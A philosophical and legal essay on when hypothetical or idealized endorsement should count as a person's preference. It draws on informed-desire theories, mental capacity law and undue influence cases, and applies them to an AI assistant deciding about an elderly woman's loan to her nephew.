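A fully informed person would have been exposed to anything that would change their values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this effect may decide not to read the novel. If full information includes the experience of reading every book, the altruist's informed self is an egoist, even though reading the novel corrected no false beliefs.

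### Asking for less than everything

The simplest way to avoid relying on galaxy Joe is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which a person knows all there is to know about their options. Rosati might accept an account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing, and she describes "ordinary optimal conditions" in which someone is free of emotional distress and has the available information. Loughran suggests a similar limit, based on what you would choose if you were fully aware of the information that you yourself would consider relevant, and few people would wonder why they should care about that choice.

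The outcome then depends on what makes a fact relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever it would change a person's desires, facts about snails are relevant for anyone who would want to count grass after learning them. Loughran's version excludes them because hardly anyone thinks that snails bear on how to spend an afternoon. But Ruth may also overlook a fact that matters, such as other lenders' right to be repaid first, because she has never heard of it. A list of the subjects the assistant has left out would help here too.

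With this limit, Rosati's objections are much weaker, because Ruth can read a page about debts without changing character. Sobel's objection also matters much less, because Ruth has to compare only a few possible versions of the next ten years, not every life she could lead. Velleman's objection still applies, because even a single page of facts has to present them in some form. Half of Loeb's dilemma also remains, because something Ruth would never consider relevant could still harm her.

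Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, goes further and drops the information condition, holding that what is good for people is getting what they actually desire. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* raises a similar possibility. If the adviser shares A's ultimate goals, we could simply ask what would best achieve them. Suppose Ruth wants her nephew to do well and wants to stay in her own home. Whether the loan would help then depends on the business and her savings, and nobody has to imagine an ideal Ruth. This is often the best approach, but it is less helpful when Ruth's goals conflict, or when she lacks a desire only because she has never encountered its object. Sobel's example is someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it.

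Another reply, from a reader of Gwern's summary, is to accept that some lives have no definite ranking. We don't reject a definition of baldness because it leaves some heads undecided. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend life A and others life B, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This greatly weakens Velleman's objection, because disagreement between fair presentations would show that the lives have no definite ranking, not that the method had failed. Sobel's adviser would also no longer need to rank every pair of lives. The reply doesn't answer Rosati's first argument, since all the informed versions might agree only because they have all stopped caring about what the actual person cares about. A practical drawback is that the undecided cases may include many of those in which people most wanted advice.

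### What an information condition can still demand

An information condition can still require a person to give up false beliefs about the option, learn the facts that they would consider relevant once they knew of them, and see those facts presented in more than one accurate way. If a decision depends on what something is like, the condition can also require some direct experience, as long as the experience does not change what the person cares about so much that someone else is effectively answering. Like the legal standard of materiality, this condition is one the actual person can often meet. Meeting it cannot guarantee an answer or settle which of two conflicting values should take priority.

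For Ruth, this could mean reading about her nephew's debts both as figures and as a description of a bad year. She could also spend a day at the care home she might need if her savings ran out, which she may not be able to judge from a description. If she still wants to make the loan however the assistant presents the facts, her endorsement is fairly good evidence that the loan fits what she cares about, though she may just be used to giving in to her nephew. If her answer keeps changing with the presentation, the assistant can tell her what seems to be changing her mind, but it has no good reason to settle the question by asking what she would think after living a billion versions of her life.

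## Mental capacity and deciding for people who lack it

Ruth could have a fair page of facts about the loan and still be unable to use it, for example because a new painkiller has left her drowsy and confused. It then seems reasonable to ask what she would say with a clear head. Courts ask similar questions about patients with dementia, brain injuries or severe mental illness. They first decide whether the person has capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it is needed. If the person lacks it, someone else has to decide, often by considering what the person would have chosen.

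### Four abilities and the English test

American courts have used several different standards for capacity. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso sorted them into four abilities:

- Understanding means grasping what the doctor has said about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives.
- Appreciation means accepting that this information applies to oneself. A patient might correctly explain what schizophrenia is and still deny having any of its symptoms.
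- Reasoning means comparing the options and thinking through their consequences.
- Expressing a choice means being able to settle on an option and communicate it.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Failing at any one of these is enough, though a person who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity. The Act does not list appreciation as a requirement. In an earlier case, Re C, the judge had asked whether the patient believed the information, and University Hospital Southampton explains that the Act replaced this requirement with the ability to use the information.

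Three rules protect people from losing control of their decisions too easily. Others must assume a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding the person can't. They also may not treat someone as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise.

### A patient who refused dialysis

The rule about unwise decisions was central to *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), heard by the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who may lack capacity. The patient had damaged her liver and kidneys in a suicide attempt and would almost certainly die without dialysis. One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 percent, though it was falling as the weeks passed. She refused to continue dialysis. She had built her life around her looks, money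 and what she called a "sparkly" lifestyle, and she did not want to be old or poor. Her daughters thought the refusal was entirely in character.

Two psychiatrists concluded that she could not use or weigh the information because she rigidly insisted that she would never recover. A third thought she had capacity but gave no reasons in his report. Mr Justice MacDonald ruled that the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity.

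MacDonald found that she had sometimes accepted that she might recover. She told the third psychiatrist, "I know that I could get better," but added that she didn't want to. Her doctors had also been less consistently hopeful than the other two psychiatrists supposed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could be sure how well she would recover, so some of her pessimism reflected what she had heard. Above all, MacDonald distinguished being unable to weigh a fact from weighing it and giving it no importance.

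MacDonald worried that one of the psychiatrists had made the test too strict by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". Many healthy people would fail that test when deciding whether to marry. But he also called the case finely balanced, and it mattered that the hospital had to prove its claim.

Ruth's assistant could make the psychiatrist's mistake too. If it thinks the loan is foolish and treats her yes as a sign of confusion, it will accept only the answers it already agrees with.

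### Measuring the four abilities

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 249 hospital patients: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a person from the community who had none of these illnesses and was similar in age, sex, race, education and occupation.

The researchers tested understanding by describing an illness and its treatments and asking participants to explain them in their own words. They tested appreciation by asking patients whether they had the symptoms in their records and whether treatment might help. They tested reasoning by asking participants to recommend a treatment for someone in a story, explain why, and solve problems involving probabilities. The table gives the percentage of each group with impaired scores.

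| Ability | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 24 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Appreciation | 23 | 12 | 2 | Not tested |
| At least one of these | 52 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Only about 5 percent of the participants who took the reasoning test could not state a choice. Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on all three of the other abilities, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for testing the person. "Impaired" here means scoring below a cutoff that very few people in the community groups fell under, not that a court would have found the patient incapable. The study probably also underestimates how common serious problems are, because doctors excluded some of the most disturbed patients.

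The tests often identified different people. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which uses the same data, reports that the standards cannot be ranked from easy to hard. For example, a patient can reason well from the belief that the doctors are trying to poison him. The condition "if she had capacity" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which abilities she would have.

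Some apparent incapacity comes from poor explanations. In one study, participants heard the information once without a break and then again one paragraph at a time. The average understanding score rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10 among patients with schizophrenia, and from 6.1 to 8.4 in their matched community group. The repetition may have helped as much as the division into paragraphs.

Grisso and Appelbaum also point out that doctors tend to question a patient's capacity only when the patient refuses treatment. About 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refuse, far fewer than have impaired scores. So many patients who agree to treatment probably have serious trouble deciding without anyone checking. A developer who looked for confusion only in users' complaints would likewise miss it in users who approve.

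Assessors sometimes disagree about the same person's capacity. The psychiatrists disagreed about the patient who refused dialysis, and her medical records show that other doctors had also disagreed. Even with written scoring rules, some research assistants in the MacArthur study scored parts of the reasoning test unreliably, so a master scorer rescored every participant's answers. *The MacCAT-T* describes a shorter structured interview that the researchers planned for clinics. Asking every patient about the same abilities should make assessments easier to compare, but Grisso and Appelbaum warn that no single cutoff score can fit every case, because the ability a person needs varies with the treatment and its likely consequences.

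### Should riskier choices require more capacity?

Most people would want Ruth to be more alert when she lends $120,000 than when she buys a birthday card. In 1989, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a capacity test balances respect for people's choices against protecting them from harm, so the ability it requires should rise with the danger of the choice. Lord Donaldson, an English judge, similarly said in the 1992 case Re T that more serious decisions require greater capacity.

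The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that this can make a patient capable of saying yes but not no. Suppose a safe operation would save a woman's life. Let a be her ability to decide, and let t(yes) and t(no) be the abilities required to accept and to refuse. Refusing is much more dangerous, so t(no) is higher than t(yes), and her ability may fall between them:

t(yes) ≤ a < t(no)

The doctors will then operate if the patient agrees, and may also operate if she refuses, so her answer makes little difference. The risk of a decision is also a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Refusing a simple operation can be fatal but easy to understand, while a fairly safe investment can be very hard to follow.

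Defenders can rightly reply that accepting and refusing are different decisions with different consequences, but the patient needs to understand both sets of consequences whichever option she chooses. A better version keeps the required ability the same and has assessors check it more carefully when a mistake would be serious. Ruth's assistant could then ask her more questions about the loan than about the card without holding her to a higher standard of reasoning. This is still risky, because an assessor who keeps asking questions until he finds a flaw will probably find one.

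### What Joseph Saikewicz would have chosen

When a person lacks capacity, American courts often use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen. This is a legal version of hypothetical endorsement, and it was first used for decisions about money. In 1816, an English court used it to allow a gift from an incapacitated person's estate to someone that person had no duty to support. In 1969, a Kentucky court used similar reasoning to let surgeons take a kidney from a man who could not consent. In both cases, the court relied on a person's supposed consent to let others take something from them.

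In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied the doctrine to a man who had never been able to make such decisions. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and could not speak. He had lived in institutions for more than fifty years. He had a fatal form of leukemia, and chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, which would probably last 2 to 13 months. Untreated, he would probably die within weeks or months, but without pain.

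Most people who can choose accept chemotherapy in this situation. The judges thought this did not directly show what Saikewicz would have chosen, because other patients know why they are suffering and have hope to help them through it. A fairer question is how many people would accept if they knew only that strangers would take them somewhere unfamiliar, perhaps tie them down, and hurt them for weeks for reasons they could not understand.

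The judges therefore asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". In the notation used for Ruth, p is Saikewicz and C makes him competent. p_C then decides about chemotherapy knowing that p, who would go through it, would not understand what was happening. This resembles Railton's ideal adviser. The judges concluded that Saikewicz would refuse. By the time they published their reasons, he had died without chemotherapy or pain.

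One objection is that nobody could know what a competent Saikewicz would value, because he would have lived a completely different life, perhaps with a job, friends and religious beliefs, any of which might have affected his choice. The judges filled this gap with facts about how frightening and painful the treatment would be for the actual man. These facts are good reasons not to treat him, but they don't depend on an imaginary competent version of him. The guardian whom the lower court appointed to represent him had already used much the same facts to conclude that leaving him untreated was in his best interests.

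The hypothetical question was still useful because it made the judges consider the treatment from his position instead of simply giving him what most people choose. A preference model trained on other patients' choices would probably have recommended chemotherapy.

Substituted judgment is easier to defend when the person once had capacity. In a case before the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1979), a man named Spring had irreversible dementia and needed dialysis to live. His family believed he would want to stop, and the trial judge agreed. They could draw on years of knowing him, though relatives can be wrong. The patient may also have left a clear statement. Under *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a preference someone expressed while competent gets great weight, unless they would depart from it "upon reflection and reconsideration" in their changed circumstances. This exception is sensible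 when circumstances have changed, but it also lets a judge replace what the person said with what the judge imagines they would say.

### Best interests and "best interpretation"

English law makes the hypothetical choice one consideration among several. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision-maker must act in the person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence their decision if they had capacity, and whether and when they are likely to regain it.

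The UK Supreme Court explained how to do this in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James was 68 and had spent about seven months in intensive care when his doctors asked for permission to withhold some treatments if he got worse. An appeal judge had suggested asking what a reasonable patient would want. Lady Hale disagreed and held that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the individual patient's place. Jones (2014), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James [2013] UKSC 67* explains that a treatment can therefore be worthwhile even if it does nothing for the underlying disease. James might have valued more time with his family even if he could never leave hospital.

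The patient's likely wishes are not always decisive. Lady Hale wrote that "we cannot always have what we want," and Davidson (2014) notes in *Best interests* that patients cannot demand treatment their doctors consider clinically wrong for them.

In 1993, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, developed gangrene in his foot. His surgeon gave him at best a 15 percent chance of surviving without an amputation, but he said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. In Re C, the judge found that he had capacity and barred any hospital from amputating without his consent. He apparently lived for at least another ten years.

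In 2015, another man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let doctors amputate his infected foot. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) reports that Mr B, who was 73, had long heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge found that Mr B lacked capacity but refused to authorize the operation, largely because of Mr B's wishes and beliefs. The judge thought imagining Mr B without his illness and unusual beliefs made no more sense than imagining "an unmusical Mozart".

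This remark is a serious challenge to hypothetical endorsement. If C removes Mr B's schizophrenia, p_C might accept the amputation, but he would also lack the voices that had been part of Mr B's life for years. Mr B would hardly recognize p_C as the same man, so p_C has a weak claim to decide about his foot.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* goes further and rejects systems that remove a person's legal right to decide, even for a single decision. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, decisions should be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. For Saikewicz, this would mean studying how he reacted to needles, strangers and unfamiliar rooms, without imagining what he would think if he were competent.

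This approach keeps attention on the actual person, but it is less clear what to do when their will and preferences conflict. Suppose a delirious woman pulls out her drip, having asked the day before for every possible treatment. Her will at this moment is to be rid of the drip, but her settled preference is to live. Whoever interprets her will and preferences has to choose between them, and the natural reason for keeping the drip is that she would want it if she were not delirious. That reason appeals to her hypothetical endorsement, which is therefore hard to avoid completely.

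English law has recently moved a little towards taking the attitudes of people without capacity at face value. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) describes a ruling of 2 June 2026 on the right to liberty. According to Hall (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, the case arose from a plan to let people without capacity consent to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The UK Supreme Court held that such people can validly consent if they have a basic understanding of their living circumstances and show that they accept them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. This caution is important because someone who has stopped objecting to confinement may only have given up.

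### Restoring and enhancing

A capacity test sets a modest standard. The patient who refused dialysis only had to be able to use the main facts, and once she could, it did not matter that a wiser person might have chosen differently. Yudkowsky's "thought faster" has no such limit. Restoring someone brings them up to the threshold for a decision or back to their usual level, while enhancing them raises them far above it, even if they could already decide well.

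One argument for allowing only restoration is that enhancement would allow anyone's actual decision to be overruled. Everyone reasons badly compared with a version of themselves who thinks a thousand times faster. If that version's decision took priority, a hospital could override any refusal by arguing that the patient would accept if she were clever enough. The capacity threshold prevents this because everyone above it has the same right to decide.

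The restored person's views are also easier to find out. Ruth had a clear head last week and will probably have one again tomorrow, so the assistant can check what she said then or wait and ask her. It can't do either with a Ruth who thinks a thousand times faster, so an error in predicting her views, or a change in her values along the way, could go unnoticed indefinitely.

On the other hand, a threshold determines who may decide, but not what is good for them. Suppose the loan agreement contains a clause that would let other lenders take the business's assets first, and Ruth could not understand it even at her best, so restoring her to her usual level would not help. In judging whether the loan is good for her, it seems perverse to ignore what she would think if she could understand the clause.

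Restoration also depends on an idea of what is normal for a person. Two people might be unable to understand percentages, one since a stroke and the other all their life. Both might make the same bad loan for the same reason, but a condition that only restores abilities would help only the first. Saikewicz never had capacity, so imagining him as competent was already a very large enhancement. A strict rule against enhancement would therefore exclude the condition used in a leading case on substituted judgment.

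People also routinely improve their thinking with calculators, notes and accountants. Even the healthy participants in Grisso and Appelbaum's study understood more when they heard the information again in smaller pieces. But these aids leave the actual person in charge. Ruth can ask the accountant what the clause means, and reject his advice if she thinks he has missed the point.

This suggests that the limit on enhancement depends on what the endorsement is for. If Ruth_C is only evidence of what is good for Ruth, C can make her much better at reading contracts, provided the assistant can explain to the actual Ruth what Ruth_C noticed. "The bank would get its money back before you do" is something Ruth can understand and check. If Ruth_C's reasons are beyond anything Ruth could follow, her verdict may still be a reason to slow down and get advice, but it gives the assistant very little justification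 for overruling a decision Ruth is able to make herself.

The case for enhancement is stronger when no actual person could make the decision well, because an enhanced judge would then not displace a competent one. This may be true of some choices about humanity's distant future. But in these cases people would also find it hardest to tell whether a prediction of the enhanced judge's decision was right.

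### Ruth on a day when medication clouds her thinking

Suppose Ruth has had a hip operation and is taking a strong painkiller. On Tuesday afternoon, she tells her assistant to send her nephew the $120,000. When it asks what would happen if he couldn't repay her, she says he always repays her, loses track of the amount, and asks whether she has already sent the money.

The assistant should assess whether Ruth can do what the decision requires, and the painkiller alone doesn't show that she can't. About two hours after taking an opioid, the patient in the dialysis case said she knew she could get better, and MacDonald still relied on her words, along with other evidence of her views. The assistant could explain one fact at a time and ask Ruth to put each into her own words. If she still can't follow, it should wait, because the loan is not urgent and she will probably think more clearly in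 the morning.

It is less obvious what condition the assistant should wait for Ruth to be in. The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency*, a report of the Re T judgment, lists pain and fatigue as well as drugs among the things that can temporarily remove capacity. Without her medication, Ruth might be in too much pain to think. It would be better to wait until she is rested and comfortable, which may well involve a lower dose of the same drug. If she has to take it for the rest of her life, her judgment during her best hours on it is the right standard, because the person she was two years ago will not have to live with the decision.

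If Ruth says yes again on Wednesday and can explain the risks, the assistant has her actual answer and no longer needs a hypothetical one. If she had said no on Tuesday, it should have left the money where it was. This treats her yes and her no differently, but it doesn't raise Wicclair's problem, because nobody is overriding her refusal. If the money stays where it is, she can still send it later, but she may not be able to get it back once it's sent.

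A developer who uses Ruth's answers as training data should likewise record her yes on Tuesday as weak evidence of what she wants. But throwing out every answer from people on strong medication would exclude the views of many sick and elderly people who can think clearly.

Some decisions cannot wait until Wednesday. If Ruth's home insurance expires on Tuesday night, the assistant can ask, as in Saikewicz's case, what a clear-headed Ruth would want if she knew she would be confused that day. She would almost certainly want it to renew the insurance and leave the loan alone. Asking her on the morning before the operation would be even better, because she could give the instruction herself.

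## Undue influence: when agreement does not count as the person's own

By Wednesday, Ruth may be thinking clearly and understand the accounts well, and still say yes because her nephew visits every day and she can't face disappointing him. Neither more information nor better concentration would fix this. Courts sometimes cancel an agreement for this kind of reason, called undue influence, even if the person knew exactly what she was signing. In the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the leading English case, Lord Nicholls explained that judges look at how a person came to intend the agreement. If someone else produced that intention by unacceptable means, judges do not treat the agreement as an expression of the person's free will.

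### Lies, threats and influence

Misrepresentation means using a false statement to get someone's agreement. If Ruth's nephew falsely tells her that the business has no debts, she can correct the mistake by learning the truth, so a condition that she be informed is enough. Lord Nicholls allowed for some exaggeration when people talk about the future of their own business, but not for an inaccurate account of the deal.

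Duress means using an illegitimate threat to get someone to agree. The victim may still reason well. In the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the majority explained that people under duress usually know "only too well" what they are doing and choose the lesser of two evils. If the nephew threatened to smash Ruth's windows, paying him might be her most sensible option.

Undue influence can occur without a lie or a threat. Ruth might trust her nephew so completely that she agrees to whatever he suggests without any pressure from him. Open pressure can also count, so undue influence overlaps with duress. Australian courts separately recognize unconscionable conduct, in which one side exploits a serious disadvantage that makes it hard for the other to judge her own interests, even though she may have decided independently.

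### How the presumption works

Miss Allcard, a merchant's daughter, joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871. According to *Allcard v Skinner*, she took vows of poverty and obedience, and within three days of becoming a member she made a will leaving everything to the sisterhood's head, Miss Skinner. She later also handed over railway stock. She left the sisterhood in 1879 and eventually sued to recover her property. In 1887, The Spectator reported from the trial that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

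The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that her gifts had been open to challenge. She had made them to a woman she had vowed to obey, under rules that forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. She still lost, because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long after leaving. In a passage quoted in legalguide.ie's *Undue Influence Remedies*, Lord Justice Cotton, one of the judges, distinguished cases where there is proof that the recipient used influence to get the gift from cases where judges presume it from the relationship itself.

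Lord Nicholls set out how this presumption works in modern English law:

1. The person challenging the transaction shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained some power over her. Judges take this influence for granted between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, but not between husband and wife.
2. She also shows that the transaction calls for an explanation. For a gift, this means that it is too large for friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it.
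3. If she shows both, the judge may infer undue influence unless the other person produces evidence against it. The worse the transaction is for her, the better his explanation has to be.
4. He can rebut the inference by showing that she made the decision freely. The judge then weighs all the evidence.

Without the second step, judges would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. The third step helps because influence within a family often leaves little direct evidence. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their future inheritance to pay his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressured them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

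Etridge combined eight cases in which wives had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure debts owed by their husbands or their husbands' businesses. Lord Nicholls thought that such a guarantee did not ordinarily call for an explanation, because a husband and wife usually share financial gains and losses. This reason is much weaker for Ruth, who does not live on the profits of her nephew's business.

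### What independent advice has to achieve

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British colonies, considered what this advice must cover. An elderly woman had signed a deed giving land in Singapore to her nephew. According to *Fiduciary Relationships*, she could not read, and he managed all her affairs. A lawyer acting in good faith made sure she understood the deed and was signing it freely.

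But the lawyer did not find out that the land was almost everything she owned, or tell her that she could leave it to her nephew in her will, which would have let her keep it for life and stay free to change her mind. The judges set the gift aside. They did not require legal advice in every case, but a lawyer who knew so little about her position could do little to make her decision independent.

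Even excellent advice may not show that a gift was the giver's own decision because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, someone can fully understand a large gift and still be acting under another person's influence. Judges therefore have to decide whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", meaning that it freed the giver to make up their own mind.

He also described what a solicitor should do for a wife who is about to guarantee her husband's debts. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and discuss how much her husband owes and whether he could repay it some other way. The solicitor should tell her that the decision is hers alone and ask whether she wants to go ahead or negotiate better terms. If she wants to make a financially unwise deal for her own reasons, the solicitor cannot veto it, and should refuse to act for her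 only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

Lord Nicholls allowed this solicitor to work for the husband as well, provided there was no conflict of interest. This keeps costs down, and some wives prefer a lawyer they know. But he accepted that others might find it hard to speak openly to their husband's lawyer, and those wives probably need the advice most.

### The worst agreement the solicitor had seen

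In *Thorne v Kennedy*, Ms Thorne received accurate and emphatic advice and ignored it. Mr Kennedy was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. She was 36, had no substantial assets, and moved to Australia in 2007 to marry him. He had told her early on that she would have to sign a paper because his money was for his children.

About 11 days before the wedding, when Thorne's family had already arrived and her dress was ready, her fiancé told her there would be no wedding unless she signed. He drove her to an independent solicitor and waited in the car. The agreement gave her nothing if they separated within three years, and a single payment of $50,000 if they separated later without children. The solicitor urged her not to sign, and Thorne understood that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. In November she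 signed a nearly identical agreement, again against the solicitor's advice, and the couple separated in 2011.

The trial judge found that Thorne had believed she had no choice, because without the marriage she would have had no job, visa, home or community. An appeal court disagreed, partly because Thorne had accepted Kennedy's wish to protect his children and had not been concerned about what she would receive if they separated. The High Court of Australia restored the trial judge's decision. Five of the seven judges found undue influence, and part of their evidence was the fact that she signed despite such strong advice against it. They did not presume undue influence from the engagement, because they thought engaged couples were too varied. All seven judges found unconscionable conduct, and two of them relied on that alone (Barnett, 2017, *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?*).

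In *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, Maher and Puttick (2020) explain that lawyers had generally regarded independent advice as an answer to many such claims, and that the Thorne decision apparently changes this. Thorne learned from the advice what the agreement meant, but she still had nowhere to go if she refused. However, people often accept bad terms because their alternatives are worse, and courts can't cancel every such agreement. The majority answered that Thorne's case involved much more than unequal wealth. She relied on Kennedy for everything, and he had created much of the urgency.

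### Signs of overpersuasion

Pressure can overcome a person's resistance within hours. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. According to Quimbee's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, the district superintendent and the principal of Odorizzi's school came to his home after he was released on bail. They threatened to suspend him and publicize the dismissal proceedings unless he resigned at once. He signed a resignation the day after his arrest.

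In the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges decided that these allegations, if true, could amount to undue influence, though not to duress. They listed seven signs that persuasion has become excessive:

- raising the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting that the person finish it at once
- dwelling on the terrible consequences of delay
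- using several persuaders against one person
- leaving that person without an adviser
- telling them there is no time to consult one

Several of these signs together suggest overpersuasion, even if others are absent. They could be useful in preference learning because many are observable. An assistant might know that Ruth approved the loan at 11 p.m., ten minutes after her nephew told her that the offer expired at midnight, without knowing how she felt.

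Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010), in *Undue Influence*, noted that California's Probate Code, which covers wills and gifts, used the term without defining it. The state has since adopted a definition, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, section 15610.70. It covers "excessive persuasion" that overcomes someone's free will and leads to an unfair result. Courts must consider four matters:

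| Matter | Examples in the statute | What to ask about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, age, distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew of it | Does she see anyone except her nephew while she recovers from surgery? |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Being a relative, carer, professional or expert | Does she assume that he understands business better than she does? |
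| The influencer's actions or tactics | Controlling medication, visitors, information or sleep; using affection or intimidation; haste or secrecy | Has he hurried her, or asked her not to tell her sister? |
| The fairness of the result | The economic effect, what the victim got in return, and any departure from earlier plans | Are the interest and repayment terms fair, and has she refused such loans before? |

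An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence, which leaves people free to be generous.

### Led but not driven

The California statute includes affection among possible tactics, but most family decisions involve affection. In Hall v Hall (1868), the English judge Sir James Wilde tried to separate ordinary persuasion from coercion. A wife had influenced her husband's will, and Papers Past's *Undue Influence* reports that he was undoubtedly sane. Wilde told the jury that it is legitimate to appeal to affection, gratitude or pity, but not to make threats or to nag so persistently that the person gives in for peace and quiet. Someone making a will, he said, "may be led but not driven". The jury found against the will.

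In *Rea v Rea* (2024), the Court of Appeal applied this test to a family a little like Ruth's. Anna Rea was in her eighties and used a wheelchair, and her daughter Rita had lived with and cared for her since 2009. Anna's earlier will had divided everything equally among her four children, but in 2015 she made a new one leaving her house to Rita. Rita made the appointment with the solicitor, and Anna insisted that Rita be in the room. The trial judge found that Rita had coerced her, citing Anna's dependence, Rita's forceful personality and Rita's unreliable evidence.

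The Court of Appeal overturned this finding. Anna had rejected several of Rita's suggestions in front of the solicitor. She had told her doctor that she wanted Rita to have the house when Rita was not there, and at a second meeting without Rita she had changed other parts of the draft. She also had an understandable reason for favouring Rita, who had looked after her, while she felt her sons had abandoned her. As for the appointment, elderly people commonly ask their children to make one. Rita might have encouraged her mother to change the will, but encouragement is lawful, and nothing showed that coercion was the more likely explanation.

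English courts do not presume undue influence in wills, so Anna's sons had to prove coercion. If Anna had given Rita the house during her lifetime, Rita might have had to explain the gift. One good reason for the difference is that a person may need what she gives away while alive, but she can keep using what she leaves in a will until she dies. Ruth's loan is a lifetime transaction, so the stricter rule for lifetime gifts is the better guide to her case.

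### Impaired will or wrongful conduct

Judges disagree about what is wrong with an agreement made under undue influence. On one view, the weaker person's will is impaired, so the decision is not really hers. In Allcard, Cotton held that courts can set a gift aside even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In Hammond v Osborn (2002), Sir Martin Nourse quoted Cotton's words and complained that misconceptions about such cases persisted. The majority in Thorne likewise held that pressure can lead to undue influence without being improper.

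The other view is that the stronger person has behaved wrongly. Lord Nicholls wrote in Etridge that undue influence "means that influence has been misused". This view can cover people who mean well if it counts omissions as wrongdoing. According to *Daniel v Drew*, a summary of a 2005 case about an 85-year-old woman, actual undue influence requires an act that twists the victim's mind. When courts presume influence, the fault may instead be a failure to make sure the victim had independent advice.

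The two views imply different conditions for a hypothetical endorsement. The view that places the fault in Ruth's will requires that she can decide independently of her nephew. The other places the fault in his conduct, so it requires that he treats her fairly. Suppose Ruth is lonely and has agreed to everything he has suggested for years. She would still say yes if he showed her all the accounts and told her to take her time, but she might say no if she could decide independently.

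Thorne's choice also depends on which condition applies. If Kennedy had shown her the agreement months earlier and offered to pay for her family's journey home, she might still have signed, because she had no home or job to return to. If she had been independent of him, with her own income and a right to stay in Australia, she would probably have refused the terms.

The impaired-will view is the better starting point for preference learning. If Ruth's agreement merely repeats her nephew's opinion, it is poor evidence of what she wants, however kind he is. His conduct matters more in deciding who should bear the loss if he cannot repay her. Making him return money he has already spent seems harsh if he is innocent, but much less so if he got it by bullying her.

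The difficulty with the impaired-will view is that nobody decides free of all influence. A version of Ruth who did not love her nephew would be independent of him, but she would also lack one of Ruth's best reasons for making the loan. Wilde's distinction helps because the condition can remove the pressure on Ruth without changing her affection. It could be that she loves her nephew as much as she does now, but knows that he will keep visiting if she refuses.

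Another old test from the law of wills is whether the person, if able to speak freely, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". The test works well if Ruth is giving in to her nephew, because she already has a different preference and might reveal it in private. It works badly for someone like Allcard, who may have sincerely wanted to obey. An independent Allcard might have decided differently, but that would have been a new preference, which is much harder to predict.

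Courts can often avoid making this prediction because they can cancel an agreement without replacing it with the opposite one. The High Court of Australia set aside Thorne's two agreements and left another court to decide what she should receive. A developer who finds that Ruth agreed under her nephew's influence should likewise discount her agreement without recording it as a refusal.

### Ruth's nephew chooses the adviser

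Suppose Ruth's nephew has visited every day since her operation and has arranged for a financial adviser to see her about the loan. Under the English rules, a court would not assume that a nephew has influence over his aunt. His visits may show only that he is fond of her. The case for a presumption is much stronger if he also opens her post and pays her bills, and she no longer decides anything about money without him.

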